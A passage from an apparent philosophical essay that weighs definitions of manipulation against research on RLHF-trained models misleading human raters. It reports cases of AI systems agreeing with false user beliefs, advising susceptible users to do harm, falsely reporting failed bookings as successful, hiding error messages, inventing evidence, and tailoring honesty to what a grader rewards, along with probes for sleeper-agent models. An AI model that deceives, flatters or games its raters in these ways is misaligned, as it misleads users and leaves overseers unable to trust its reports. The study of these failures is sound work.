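Susser and colleagues' definition can be read in two ways. The wide reading counts missing knowledge and missing time as weaknesses, along with biases, so it covers every item on the list except the sound heuristic. This fits ordinary speech, in which a thief who picks out hurried travellers exploits their hurry. The narrow reading counts only biases, because the definition concerns how people make decisions, and hurry is a feature of the travellers' situation.

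### What raters and reward models favour

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues presented the best-known early evidence that people favor agreement. They found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia recount this finding in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

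*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a way to look for this preference in individual ratings, by finding the human labels that contribute most to a reward model's bias. Four annotators, two of them co-authors, then judged the same pairs of responses without seeing the original labels. They considered 55 of the 100 labels flagged for sycophancy to be wrong, compared with 33 of 100 chosen at random. The difference suggests a real bias, but the second figure also shows that people often disagree about such pairs anyway.

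Raters' preference for a feature is harder to separate from their preference for the good answers that tend to have it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) analysed existing preference data. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. But the structured responses may also have been better in other ways. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which a language model rewrote responses to exaggerate a single feature, such as length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

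Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. People mostly agreed with them on structure, but the reward models went against the human majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, exaggeration correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and moderately positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). General-purpose language models acting as judges picked the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

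This complicates the exploitation account, because the weakness has to belong to the person the model supposedly manipulates. A model trained to please a judge that favors vague answers will write them, but if people dislike vagueness, those answers will not persuade them. The model has then gamed the judge without manipulating anyone. Wen and colleagues' raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, so they must have shared some of the training reward's weaknesses.

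The most recent measurements cover only reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one then at the top of a standard leaderboard. To test for agreement with the user, they used only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models went along with it in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since each model could identify the right answer without the suggestion.

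The reward models also favored assertive answers. When a right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that human raters similarly punish doubt and reward confident fluency, but the argument is conceptual and includes no new measurements.

An older reward model in the test favoured long answers, as earlier research would predict, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes ranking a concise wrong solution to a school maths problem above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Formatting still matters too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists the number of paragraphs, along with length, among the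 style cues that reward models exploit.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically why training can make a model much more agreeable even when raters only slightly prefer agreement. They divide the process into two stages.

In the first stage, a reward model learns from comparisons between a response that endorses a user's false belief and one that corrects it. If raters lean towards the endorsement, the reward model has to give it a higher score to predict their choices. In the second stage, training shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. In the simplest case, where every agreeing response has one score and every correction another, their result reduces to:

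odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × score gap)

The score gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model.

Suppose the starting model endorses false beliefs 30% of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement in 60% of comparisons. Raters then favor endorsement by 1.5 to 1, so when β is 1, the score gap multiplies the model's odds of endorsement by 1.5, and its endorsement rate rises to 39%. When β is 5, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 five times and the rate reaches 76%, although the raters' preferences are no stronger. If raters had preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, training with β at 5 would have cut the rate from 30% to about 5%.

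Real responses vary in score, which adds two complications. Raters may prefer agreement in most comparisons but dislike a few agreeing responses so much that agreement has the lower average score. When training optimizes strongly for the score, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the average, so a few of them can reverse training's effect on agreement. Training also can't amplify agreement if the starting model never endorses the false belief.

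To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a mistake. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the winner more likely to be sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more likely to correct the user on the others.

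So the reward favoured correction on most questions, and optimising it does not always produce flattery. The 30 to 40% may also be inaccurate, because the instruction to agree probably made the responses warmer and more encouraging, and the reward models may have given higher scores for that warmth. The reward models were also fairly small by current standards. The second experiment is more convincing because it tested a prediction that could have failed.

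The researchers also suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer agreement. The rater may like a response that supports the user, which is a bias in the sense above. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and approve the response because it seems true, which is a lack of knowledge. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as Schulman feared, and that reward models trained on such ratings will be more sycophantic.

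### Singling out susceptible users

A model that flatters everyone may just have a bad style, but that explanation is less plausible if it gives its worst advice specifically to the people most likely to reward it.

In Williams and Carroll's simulation, a language model played users of a therapy chatbot, who described a problem such as gambling, theft or drinking and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these, and repeated the process over several rounds. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training, and its replies were almost entirely harmless at first. After training on this feedback, a version of it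 told a trusting pharmacist with a gambling addiction that selling medication from work was "more like a temporary loan".

When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot could recognise them from notes describing them as gullible or dependent on it. In a follow-up, half of the users were susceptible, but the researchers removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. The trained chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others. In another version, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

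Liking red was a reliable sign of a weakness in these users, though it is not a weakness itself. The chatbot only had to learn which users rewarded bad advice, without understanding why they were easy to please. Anyone could check that its behaviour then depended on their weakness by changing the user and keeping the problem the same.

Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only what works on raters in general. The exception is a rater who chats with the model before rating it, since the conversation may reveal a good deal about them. A chatbot that remembers its users would also have more information about them than the one in the follow-up.

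### A bias exploited or a good rule spoiled?

Suppose half the answers a rater sees are right. A cue, such as a precise figure with a named source, appears in 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 30 right ones and 10 wrong ones have the cue, so an answer with the cue is right 75% of the time. A rater who sees the cue and goes from 50% to 75% confidence that the answer is right is reasoning well.

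Now suppose training puts the cue in 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, or 45 of each. The cue no longer helps tell them apart, so a rater who sees it should still think the answer is 50% likely to be right. A rater who moves to 75% is misled. If this rater approves all the answers with the cue and no others, approval rises from 40% to 90%, while the share of correct verdicts falls from 70% to 50%.

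This rater had no bias for the model to exploit, because their trust in the cue matched the evidence until training changed the evidence. A different rater might have raised their confidence in an answer to 75% because of a cue that had always been equally common in right and wrong answers, such as a confident tone. That rater did have a bias, and training exploited it. After training, both raters make the same mistakes, so a developer can't tell them apart by studying them then. The developer would have to check how well the cue predicted correctness in the starting model's answers.

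Many real cues are probably part evidence and part bias. A rater who jumped from 50% to 90% on seeing the precise figure would have been right to move to 75% and biased in going further. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes features such as length and confidence as partly informative about quality and correlated with one another. This is one reason why penalising length in their experiment made a model overconfident and less accurate. Fein and colleagues found a similar mixture inside reward models. When they tried to remove the internal signal for agreeing with the user, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

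Continuing to trust a worthless cue could fairly be called a weakness if the rater knew that the cue had lost its value. But the developer usually has no gold label to show the rater, who therefore has little chance to find out. Similarly, a guard who lets in a thief wearing a stolen uniform has not shown a weakness for uniforms. We would say that the thief deceived the guard, and deception is Rudinow's other route to manipulation. Whether a model can deceive in this sense depends on whether deception requires an intention.

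### How well the cases fit

Agreeing with the user's stated opinion is the clearest example of exploiting a rater's bias, at least when the user approves because agreement is pleasant. A user who approves because they mistake the agreement for an independent second opinion has not shown a bias. If they learned that the model agrees with everybody and still gave it a thumbs-up, bias would explain the rating.

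The subtle fallacy about hybrid journals also fits fairly well, because people miss errors in an argument that reads smoothly, although the missing evidence also played a part. The fabricated statistics and the cherry-picked quotation rely more on the rater's reasonable trust and the three-minute limit than on bias.

The wrong program that passes the rater's tests is less clearly a case of exploiting bias. Wen and colleagues based the training reward on the habits of people who write only two or three simple tests, so training quite directly targeted a known limit of raters. But writing a few tests is a sensible way to spend ten minutes, and the habit looks more like a lack of time than a bias. The unreadable program is also a less clear case, since even an unbiased rater would struggle to follow it.

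A model can mislead a rater by hiding error messages, even if the rater has no weakness to exploit. In a similar case from Williams and Carroll's simulations, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. The users could not see the system that reported the failure.

The narrow reading therefore leaves out some of the clearest cases. The wide reading includes them, but it may also include honest mistakes, because a fair argument for a wrong answer also succeeds only when the rater lacks the knowledge or time to find the error. To exclude honest mistakes, the account must also require that the rater's weakness shaped the answer. That seems a reasonable meaning of "exploit", and an argument that follows the evidence regardless of what raters like does not meet this condition.

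The polished correct answer is awkward for both readings. Someone who plays on your vanity to get you to see a doctor has still manipulated you, so leading a rater to the right verdict doesn't rule out manipulation. If training gave the answer its polish because raters like polish more than they should, the answer seems to exploit a bias even though it is correct. A defender can reply that the evidence would have persuaded the rater anyway. This reply works for most correct answers, but not for one that the rater would have rejected in a plainer style. The gibberish that scores well fits the description perfectly, since it succeeds only by exploiting a reward model's quirks. To exclude it, one has to add that the target must be a person.

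### Can any error be called a weakness?

We could say that a rater who approves invented figures has a weakness for them, and that a rater who approves a wrong program has a weakness for that sort of program. But if weaknesses can be defined this way, "the model exploited a weakness" means only that the rater made a mistake, and every convincing wrong answer is manipulative by definition.

To avoid this, the defender has to describe the weakness without mentioning the error, and show that it also operates when nobody is being misled. A taste for agreement passes this test, because researchers can keep a response's accuracy fixed, vary whether it matches the user's opinion, and measure how much the ratings change. A weakness for convincing falsehoods doesn't pass, because the only evidence for it is the mistake it is supposed to explain. The defender also has to show that the model's behaviour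 depends on the weakness, as it did when the chatbot gave different advice to susceptible users.

These conditions make it possible to show that the account is false, but they also reduce the number of cases it covers. Agreement, flattery and undue trust in a confident tone are the most likely to remain. The invented statistics would count only if raters trusted figures more than the starting model's answers had given them reason to, and nobody has measured whether they did. The hidden error messages would not count. Someone who thinks they are manipulative could return to Rudinow's definition, which also covers deception, or follow Cohen in treating an exploited weakness as one sign of manipulation among several.

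## Can a model manipulate without meaning to mislead?

Under Rudinow's definition, an agent that hides its error messages is manipulating only if it can deceive, and people usually say "deceive" only of someone who means to mislead. The small models in Wen and colleagues' experiment probably had no intentions. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, their convincing wrong answers may not be manipulation, even if they look like it.

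### Tricks and mistakes

The trickery account makes this intention part of the definition. In Noggle's 1996 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and manipulation is the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and groundless suspicions, and a guilt trip makes people feel guiltier than they should.

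For Noggle, the ideals that matter are the ones the manipulator accepts, much as lying requires saying something one thinks is false. Claudia Mills (1995) similarly holds that manipulators offer bad reasons "disguised as good" and know that the reasons are bad. On these accounts, someone who sincerely passes on a false statistic doesn't manipulate anyone, which is the right verdict on an honest mistake. But by the same requirement, a model that has no view about whether its statistics are false doesn't manipulate anyone either.

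In 2020 Noggle broadened this view into the mistake account, mainly to cover pressure tactics such as nagging, which often involve no false belief. Noggle thinks such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. The account, which Noggle defended again in 2025, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice. This could cover a user who knows that a chatbot's praise is worthless and still clicks thumbs-up, although it is disputed whether pressure generally works through akrasia.

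The mistake account doesn't help much in deciding whether a model manipulates its raters, because every convincing wrong answer induces a mistake. If inducing a mistake is enough for manipulation, even a fair argument for a wrong answer is manipulative. If the influencer must also intend the mistake, which is how Klenk interprets Noggle, a model without intentions again can't manipulate.

Klenk thinks this requirement also excuses too many people. Some A/B testing software shows different versions of a website to different visitors and automatically adopts whichever sells more. That version may make a subscription exhausting to cancel, even though the owner only wanted an effective design and never meant to trick anyone. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update was similar, except that OpenAI soon withdrew it.

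### Weaker kinds of intention

Marcia Baron (2014) argues that manipulators need only aim to get someone to do what they want and be reckless about how they do it. They need not intend to mislead, or even be aware of their aim. Kate Manne (2014) gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to manipulate them into feeling guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls both arguments compelling.

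These arguments allow for unwitting manipulation by people, but they don't obviously extend to a language model. Baron's manipulator still has an aim, and Joan's gifts seem manipulative because we imagine the resentment behind them. Sven Nyholm (2022) suggests that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influence. A developer could then treat the behaviour as a problem without taking a position on machine minds, but would still need to know which influences are similar enough to manipulation. One could also blame a designer who took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This seems fair in the A/B testing case, but two identical models could then differ in whether they manipulate because one had a more careful developer.

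Carroll and colleagues propose that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't depend on what the system is conscious of, and is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that produce a behaviour by chance. There is no agreed way to test for intent in this sense, but they describe several proposals.

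Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and expected it to turn out at least as well as any of them. Under Henry Ashton's basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Both definitions are hard to apply to a language model because researchers can't easily read its expectations and objectives. A model that writes one answer and stops also has trouble meeting Ashton's observation condition, since it never finds out whether the rater approved.

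Zachary Kenton and colleagues offer a test that researchers can run without looking inside the model. They describe agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A model that changes its tactics whenever the old ones stop influencing people is probably doing some sort of planning.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. The honesty of copies of OpenAI's o3 depended on what they believed the grader rewarded, and the effect was much stronger late in training. By then the model was evidently acting on its expectations about grading.

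This is good evidence of intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, but the intent seems to have been to get the reward. The model was mostly honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it looks more like Baron's reckless influencer than Noggle's trickster. The grader was also automated, so the result doesn't show an attempt to mislead a person. The Claude agent that invented a second user to win over a software maintainer did target a person, and its behaviour looks much more like trickery. The trickery account may therefore fit today's capable agents reasonably well. It is a worse fit for a small model that picks an answer and argues for it.

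### What could the model have known?

A trickster has to at least believe that something is wrong with what they are offering. Two findings are relevant to whether Wen and colleagues' models met this condition.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers at Anthropic had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Wen and colleagues built their probe from two examples in which someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model answers yes in one and no in the other. They took the difference between the model's internal states in the two examples as a direction, then measured how far along that direction the model's state lay as it wrote each program.

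This worked almost perfectly on the sleeper agent, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad program than to a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method by training a small neural network as the probe and searching for the best settings and layer of the model to read. Even so, the probe did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model.

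The sleeper agent has something like a hidden switch, and the probe can apparently detect when it is on. The RLHF-trained model may have no such switch, and may write its wrong programs in the same way as its right ones. That would count against trickery, because a model concealing faults it knew about might be expected to show some internal trace of them. But a failed probe is weak evidence that there was no trace, since the model might represent the faults in a form this probe couldn't detect. Wen and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that detectors which work on deliberately misleading models may not work on models that became misleading unintentionally.

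Chandna and colleagues also found that, in the reading task, the training code had cut most stories too short to settle the question. A model that never received the relevant part of the story could not have known that its answer was wrong, so it is hard to say that it was trying to make the rater believe something it considered false.

The missing text is a weaker defence against the charge of inventing evidence. Someone who makes up a quotation disguises a bad reason as a good one, even if they don't know whether the conclusion is true. But to say the model tricked raters in this way, we would need to know whether it could tell quoting from inventing. A small model that has learned to produce arguments containing quotations might just continue with the sort of sentence that usually comes next. The probe doesn't settle this, because the original method was designed to find flawed programs,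 not fabricated quotations.

### Influence chosen for its effect

Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a manipulator is defined by a concern they lack, and that philosophers have been wrong to look for a bad intention, which a manipulator need not have.

Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. Klenk also describes a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Neither is trying to give anyone a false belief or an inappropriate desire, but Klenk thinks both are manipulating people, because they chose their methods for being effective and would have used them whether or not the methods helped anyone see a reason.

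On the indifference account, manipulation is influence that aims at some effect but whose method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the target. Unintended influence, such as the intimidating effect of a very tall person, doesn't count. A method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise their reasons and so makes them more likely to do, think or feel what those reasons support. Emotional appeals can do this too, so influence doesn't have to take the form of logical argument to avoid being manipulative. Nor does it have to come from concern for other people's goals. Someone can put up a poster to show people the real benefits of a new medicine without caring what happens to them.

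Klenk turns this into two conditions and counts anyone who fails either of them as a manipulator:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. The chosen method would in fact reveal reasons to the target.

The politician fails the first condition because the arguments were picked only to win votes. Klenk adds the second because of an imagined case in which the only way to influence *Star Trek*'s Mr Spock is to send him written proofs. Since proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, no one could ever count as manipulating him under the first condition. It isn't clear that the second condition solves this problem, because the proofs satisfy it as well. But it does mean that well-meaning people can manipulate if their methods reveal no reasons.

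These conditions mention choices and aims, which seem to require intention, but Klenk points out that we can also understand aims as functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, though it doesn't intend to. Similarly, a video site's "watch next" suggestion may have the function of keeping people watching. If its function doesn't include revealing reasons to viewers, Klenk counts it as manipulative, whatever its designers intended.

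This reading fits RLHF well. Suppose a model writes several answers to a question, and the reward model gives the highest score to one that says "a major study found". Training makes that wording slightly more likely, and after many rounds the phrase appears often because it scored well. If the reward model couldn't distinguish a real study from an invented one, the phrase spread regardless of whether it revealed a reason, so its function in the model's answers is to win approval.

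This charge doesn't require the model to know that anything is wrong, so the failed probe and the shortened stories don't weaken it. The missing text even strengthens it, because the reward model had no access to the story and so couldn't have scored an argument higher for reporting the story accurately.

Klenk compares manipulation with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech that is indifferent to the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter says whatever serves their purpose. A model that guesses between two answers and then confidently argues for its guess is closer to bullshitting than to lying.

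The account also distinguishes features selected because they win approval from accidental ones. If the limit on program length caused the tangled code, winning approval doesn't explain the tangling. The starting model's clumsy fabrications were also accidental, because they came from imitating human answers before any reward had favoured them.

### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this indifference by comparing what a model claims with what it believes. To estimate belief, they put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to the statement being true. They then defined a Bullshit Index:

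Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index near 0 means that a model's claims depend closely on its beliefs. An honest model scores near 0, and so does one that always asserts the opposite of what it believes. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs.

Their main experiment used 3,600 scenarios in which an AI assistant advises a shopper who wants a particular feature, such as 5G support, but can see only the products' prices. Depending on the scenario, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't settle the question. The researchers compared a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction.

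| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29, and evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained model's responses the top rating. The model's multiple-choice answers suggested that its information about the products had not become much less accurate, so it seems to have kept that information but stopped reporting it faithfully. An older model, Llama-2-7B, changed in much the same way.

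Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, as in the cherry-picked quotation. In the shopping scenarios, paltering increased the most, by 57.8%. Its estimated harm to the shopper also rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, while the harm from an unverified claim hardly changed.

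The increases were much smaller, roughly 4 to 10%, on two broader sets of prompts. An AI judge labelled the responses, and people agreed only slightly more often than chance about which ones contained these kinds of language. The results in the table are more reliable, because it is easier to tell whether a response claims that a phone supports 5G than whether it contains empty rhetoric.

A more basic limitation is that the index can't distinguish indifference from selective lying. Suppose half of the products have a feature and an assistant knows which ones. It claims the feature for 98% of the products that have it and 96% of those that don't. Its index is about 0.94, which looks like almost complete indifference. But an assistant that knowingly lies whenever the truth would disappoint the customer would produce the same numbers. Real liars usually tell the truth when it suits them, so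 they won't show the reversed correlation that counts as lying on this index.

The shopping assistant, unlike the model in the reading task, often had the facts, so trickery is a much more plausible charge when it claimed a feature that its information showed the product lacked. The trained model also wasn't completely indifferent, since it still claimed a feature more often when the product had it. Indifference seems to better describe the cases in which the assistant had no information and usually claimed the feature anyway.

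### Does a good answer manipulate too?

Training favoured both invented statistics and the polish of correct answers because they won raters' approval. If being favoured for that reason is enough to make an answer manipulative, a correct answer with genuine evidence also manipulates the rater. Klenk recognises the risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

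Klenk could accept that nearly every answer from a model trained on approval counts as manipulation. Klenk's account already treats the politician with the good arguments as a manipulator, and Klenk thinks manipulation is often permissible, as it can be between lovers. But if nearly every answer counts, the label doesn't help a developer decide which ones to worry about.

A defender might reply that we should ask whether training would still have rewarded a feature if it had not tracked correctness. Suppose the reward model is given the story. A relevant quotation adds 0.8 points to a right answer's score and takes 0.8 points off a wrong answer's, because the reward model detects that the quotation doesn't support the wrong answer. An assured tone adds 0.5 points to both. If quotations became equally common in right and wrong answers, they would earn nothing on average and training would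 stop favouring them, but an assured tone would still earn 0.5 points. By this test, the tone is objectionable and the quotation isn't, which seems about right.

The reply is weaker when the reward model can't check anything, as in the original reading experiment. A quotation that sounds relevant then earns the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong, so even accurate quotations fail the test. Perhaps we should accept that result, since a model that guessed correctly and happened to quote a genuine line would have argued just as confidently for the other answer. But the rater who approves has still seen a real reason, and it is odd to say that the quotation manipulated them.

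Clear writing poses a different problem for the reply, because a reward model will probably favour it in right and wrong answers alike. Clarity then doesn't track correctness, so the reply treats it like the assured tone. But clarity also helps people follow an argument and judge it, which is what Klenk means by revealing reasons. The defender should therefore ask whether training would have rewarded the feature if it had not helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Clarity could pass this test if the reward depended on that help, even if it made some mistakes more convincing, but it fails if raters simply like clear prose.

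Klenk suggests investigating such questions by comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. Wen and colleagues' comparison models, which they rewarded only for correct answers, are the closest available approximation. These models' wrong answers misled raters much less, so the reward for approval probably explains much of the other models' persuasiveness. But the comparison models had no incentive to influence raters, even by explaining their answers well. A model rewarded for arguments that lead raters to correct verdicts would match Klenk's proposal more closely.

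Even with a perfect comparison, the test would apply to a feature across many answers, because training rewards habits of writing rather than single replies. It could show that a model's confident tone is manipulative in general, but not that the tone manipulated a particular rater, who might have approved a correct answer because of its evidence.

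## Which account sorts the cases best?

The five accounts agree about only one of the eleven cases, the gibberish that scores high with a reward model, and only because the comparison below requires a human target. It uses the most defensible version of each account:

- On the bypassing account, an answer manipulates if it leaves the rater reasoning worse than a faithful report of the model's evidence would have.
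- On the covertness account, the rater could not easily notice that the answer is wrong or rests on false evidence.
- On the exploitation account, the answer wins approval through a bias of the rater's, not through ignorance or hurry, and the bias shaped the answer.
- On the trickery account, the model intends the rater to make a mistake.
- On the indifference account, training favoured whatever persuades the rater because it wins approval, whether or not it reveals a reason.

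| Case | Bypassing | Covertness | Exploitation | Trickery | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fabricated statistics | yes | yes | depends | depends | yes |
| 2. Cherry-picked quotation | depends | yes | depends | depends | yes |
| 3. Subtle fallacy | depends | depends | yes | depends | yes |
| 4. Program that passes the rater's tests | depends | yes | no | depends | yes |
| 5. Tangled program | depends | depends | no | depends | depends |
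| 6. Agreement with the user | yes | depends | yes | depends | yes |
| 7. Hidden error messages | yes | yes | no | depends | yes |
| 8. Polished correct answer | no | no | depends | no | depends |
| 9. Honest mistake | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 10. Clumsy fabrication | no | no | no | depends | no |
| 11. Gibberish | no | no | no | no | no |

Some entries are marked "depends" because a fact is missing, such as whether the model had the rest of the story in its input. Others are marked that way because a question about the account is unsettled, such as whether a rater's reason includes the tests they write.

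### Where the accounts contradict each other

The accounts give opposite answers in only three rows of the table. Of these, the honest mistake is the most damaging to the covertness account, which is the only one that counts it as manipulation. Susser and colleagues can avoid this result because their full definition also requires an intention and an exploited weakness. But hiddenness then plays no part in excluding the honest mistake.

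The exploitation account has similar trouble with hidden error messages, because even a perfectly unbiased rater would trust the clean log. Rudinow's addition of deception would let the account cover this case, but it would also bring back the question of what the model intended.

The accounts also differ on the program that passes the rater's tests, but this matters less because that case was already disputed.

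The polished correct answer is a more serious test. When its evidence is genuine, it clearly should not count as manipulation, but it could still count under either the exploitation account or the indifference account. Under both, the classification depends on why training favoured the polish, which does not affect whether this answer misled this rater.

### Scores and a ranking

The accounts do about as follows on the five tests.

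| Test | Bypassing | Covertness | Exploitation | Trickery | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible verdicts | good | poor | poor | mixed | mixed |
| Explains its verdicts | good | mixed | good | good | good |
| Avoids the question of machine intentions | good | good | good | poor | good |
| Measurable | mixed | mixed | good | poor | mixed |
| Guides design | good | poor | good | mixed | good |

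The bypassing account gets all the secure controls right and correctly classifies both of the clearest cases, the invented statistics and the hidden error messages, as manipulation. It also explains each in the same way. A faithful report would have left out the figures, shown the error, or told the user that the answer was A.

This version also avoids an objection to the idea that manipulation works by something other than argument. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that rational persuasion and other influence are too interwoven for the contrast between them to identify manipulation. Comparing an answer with a faithful report doesn't require separating rational persuasion from other influence. But the comparison is hard to make because someone has to establish what evidence the model had, so the account gets only "mixed" for measurement.

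If verdicts and explanations matter most, the bypassing account ranks first, the indifference account second and the trickery account third. The trickery account gets no case clearly wrong, but it leaves all seven misleading cases undecided until somebody knows what the model intended. That may matter less as researchers learn to test capable agents for intent. The exploitation account ranks fourth, although it would be the most useful of the five to a developer worried mainly about flattery, because an experimenter can vary flattery while holding accuracy fixed. The covertness account ranks last because it counts honest mistakes as manipulation and because its natural remedy, warning the rater, does not help a rater who cannot check.

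The choice of cases favours the bypassing account. None of the eleven involves nagging, guilt or any other open pressure, and comparison with a faithful report helps least in cases that do. For example, a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for logging off may have reported everything faithfully. The bypassing account would probably lose its lead if the table included several such cases.

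### The case for indifference

The best argument for a different ranking starts with the first seven rows, where the indifference account gives a definite yes in six and the bypassing account in only three. The indifference account also explains why training on approval produces so many different ways of misleading people, which the other accounts mostly don't. Claudia Mills, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. This is a fairly good description of a reward model that can't distinguish an invented study from a real one.

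The drawback of the indifference account is that it may also count a correct, well-supported answer as manipulative. How serious this is depends on whether calling something manipulative is a criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people use it all the time to calm each other's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. Anyone who agrees should rank the indifference account first, since they can accept that polish manipulates raters and ask separately whether it does any harm.

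However, most people who ask whether a model manipulates its raters are worried that something has gone wrong, so a verdict that covers good answers as well as bad ones is of little use to them. They would do better to judge answers by the bypassing account and keep the indifference account for rewards, where the right question is what training selects for.

### Is one account needed?

A developer could combine several accounts instead of choosing one, and count an influence as manipulation if it fits any of them. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2021 with a definition that covers influence that bypasses rationality, tricks its target or applies pressure.

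Klenk objects that a definition built this way inherits the false positives of every part. If a yes in any column of the table were enough, for example, the honest mistake would count as manipulation, since it meets the covertness account's definition. Kenton and colleagues' list does better because it leaves out covertness. With the version of the bypassing account used here, their definition excludes both the honest mistake and the polished correct answer, and it includes the guilt-tripping chatbot. Klenk's objection therefore doesn't rule out combining accounts, but it is a reason to choose them carefully.

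Two of Klenk's other objections to disjunctive definitions are harder to answer. First, a developer who wants to prevent manipulation must always specify which kind, because a remedy for one may not work against another. Second, if influences count as manipulative for different reasons, they may call for different moral and legal responses, whereas regulators tend to treat manipulation as a single problem. Klenk grants that disjunctive definitions have a practical advantage, since developers already build text classifiers for hate speech on similar lines, but he doubts that a classifier could recognise manipulation from the wording alone.

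The cluster view gives up on definitions altogether. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, argues that no single criterion is necessary for the word to apply. Influences resemble the clearest examples to a greater or lesser degree, and at the centre of the concept is the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists six features that increase the resemblance:

- an intention to influence the target in this machine-like way
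- getting into the target's head
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities
- a lack of transparency
- unwanted effects on the target
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation

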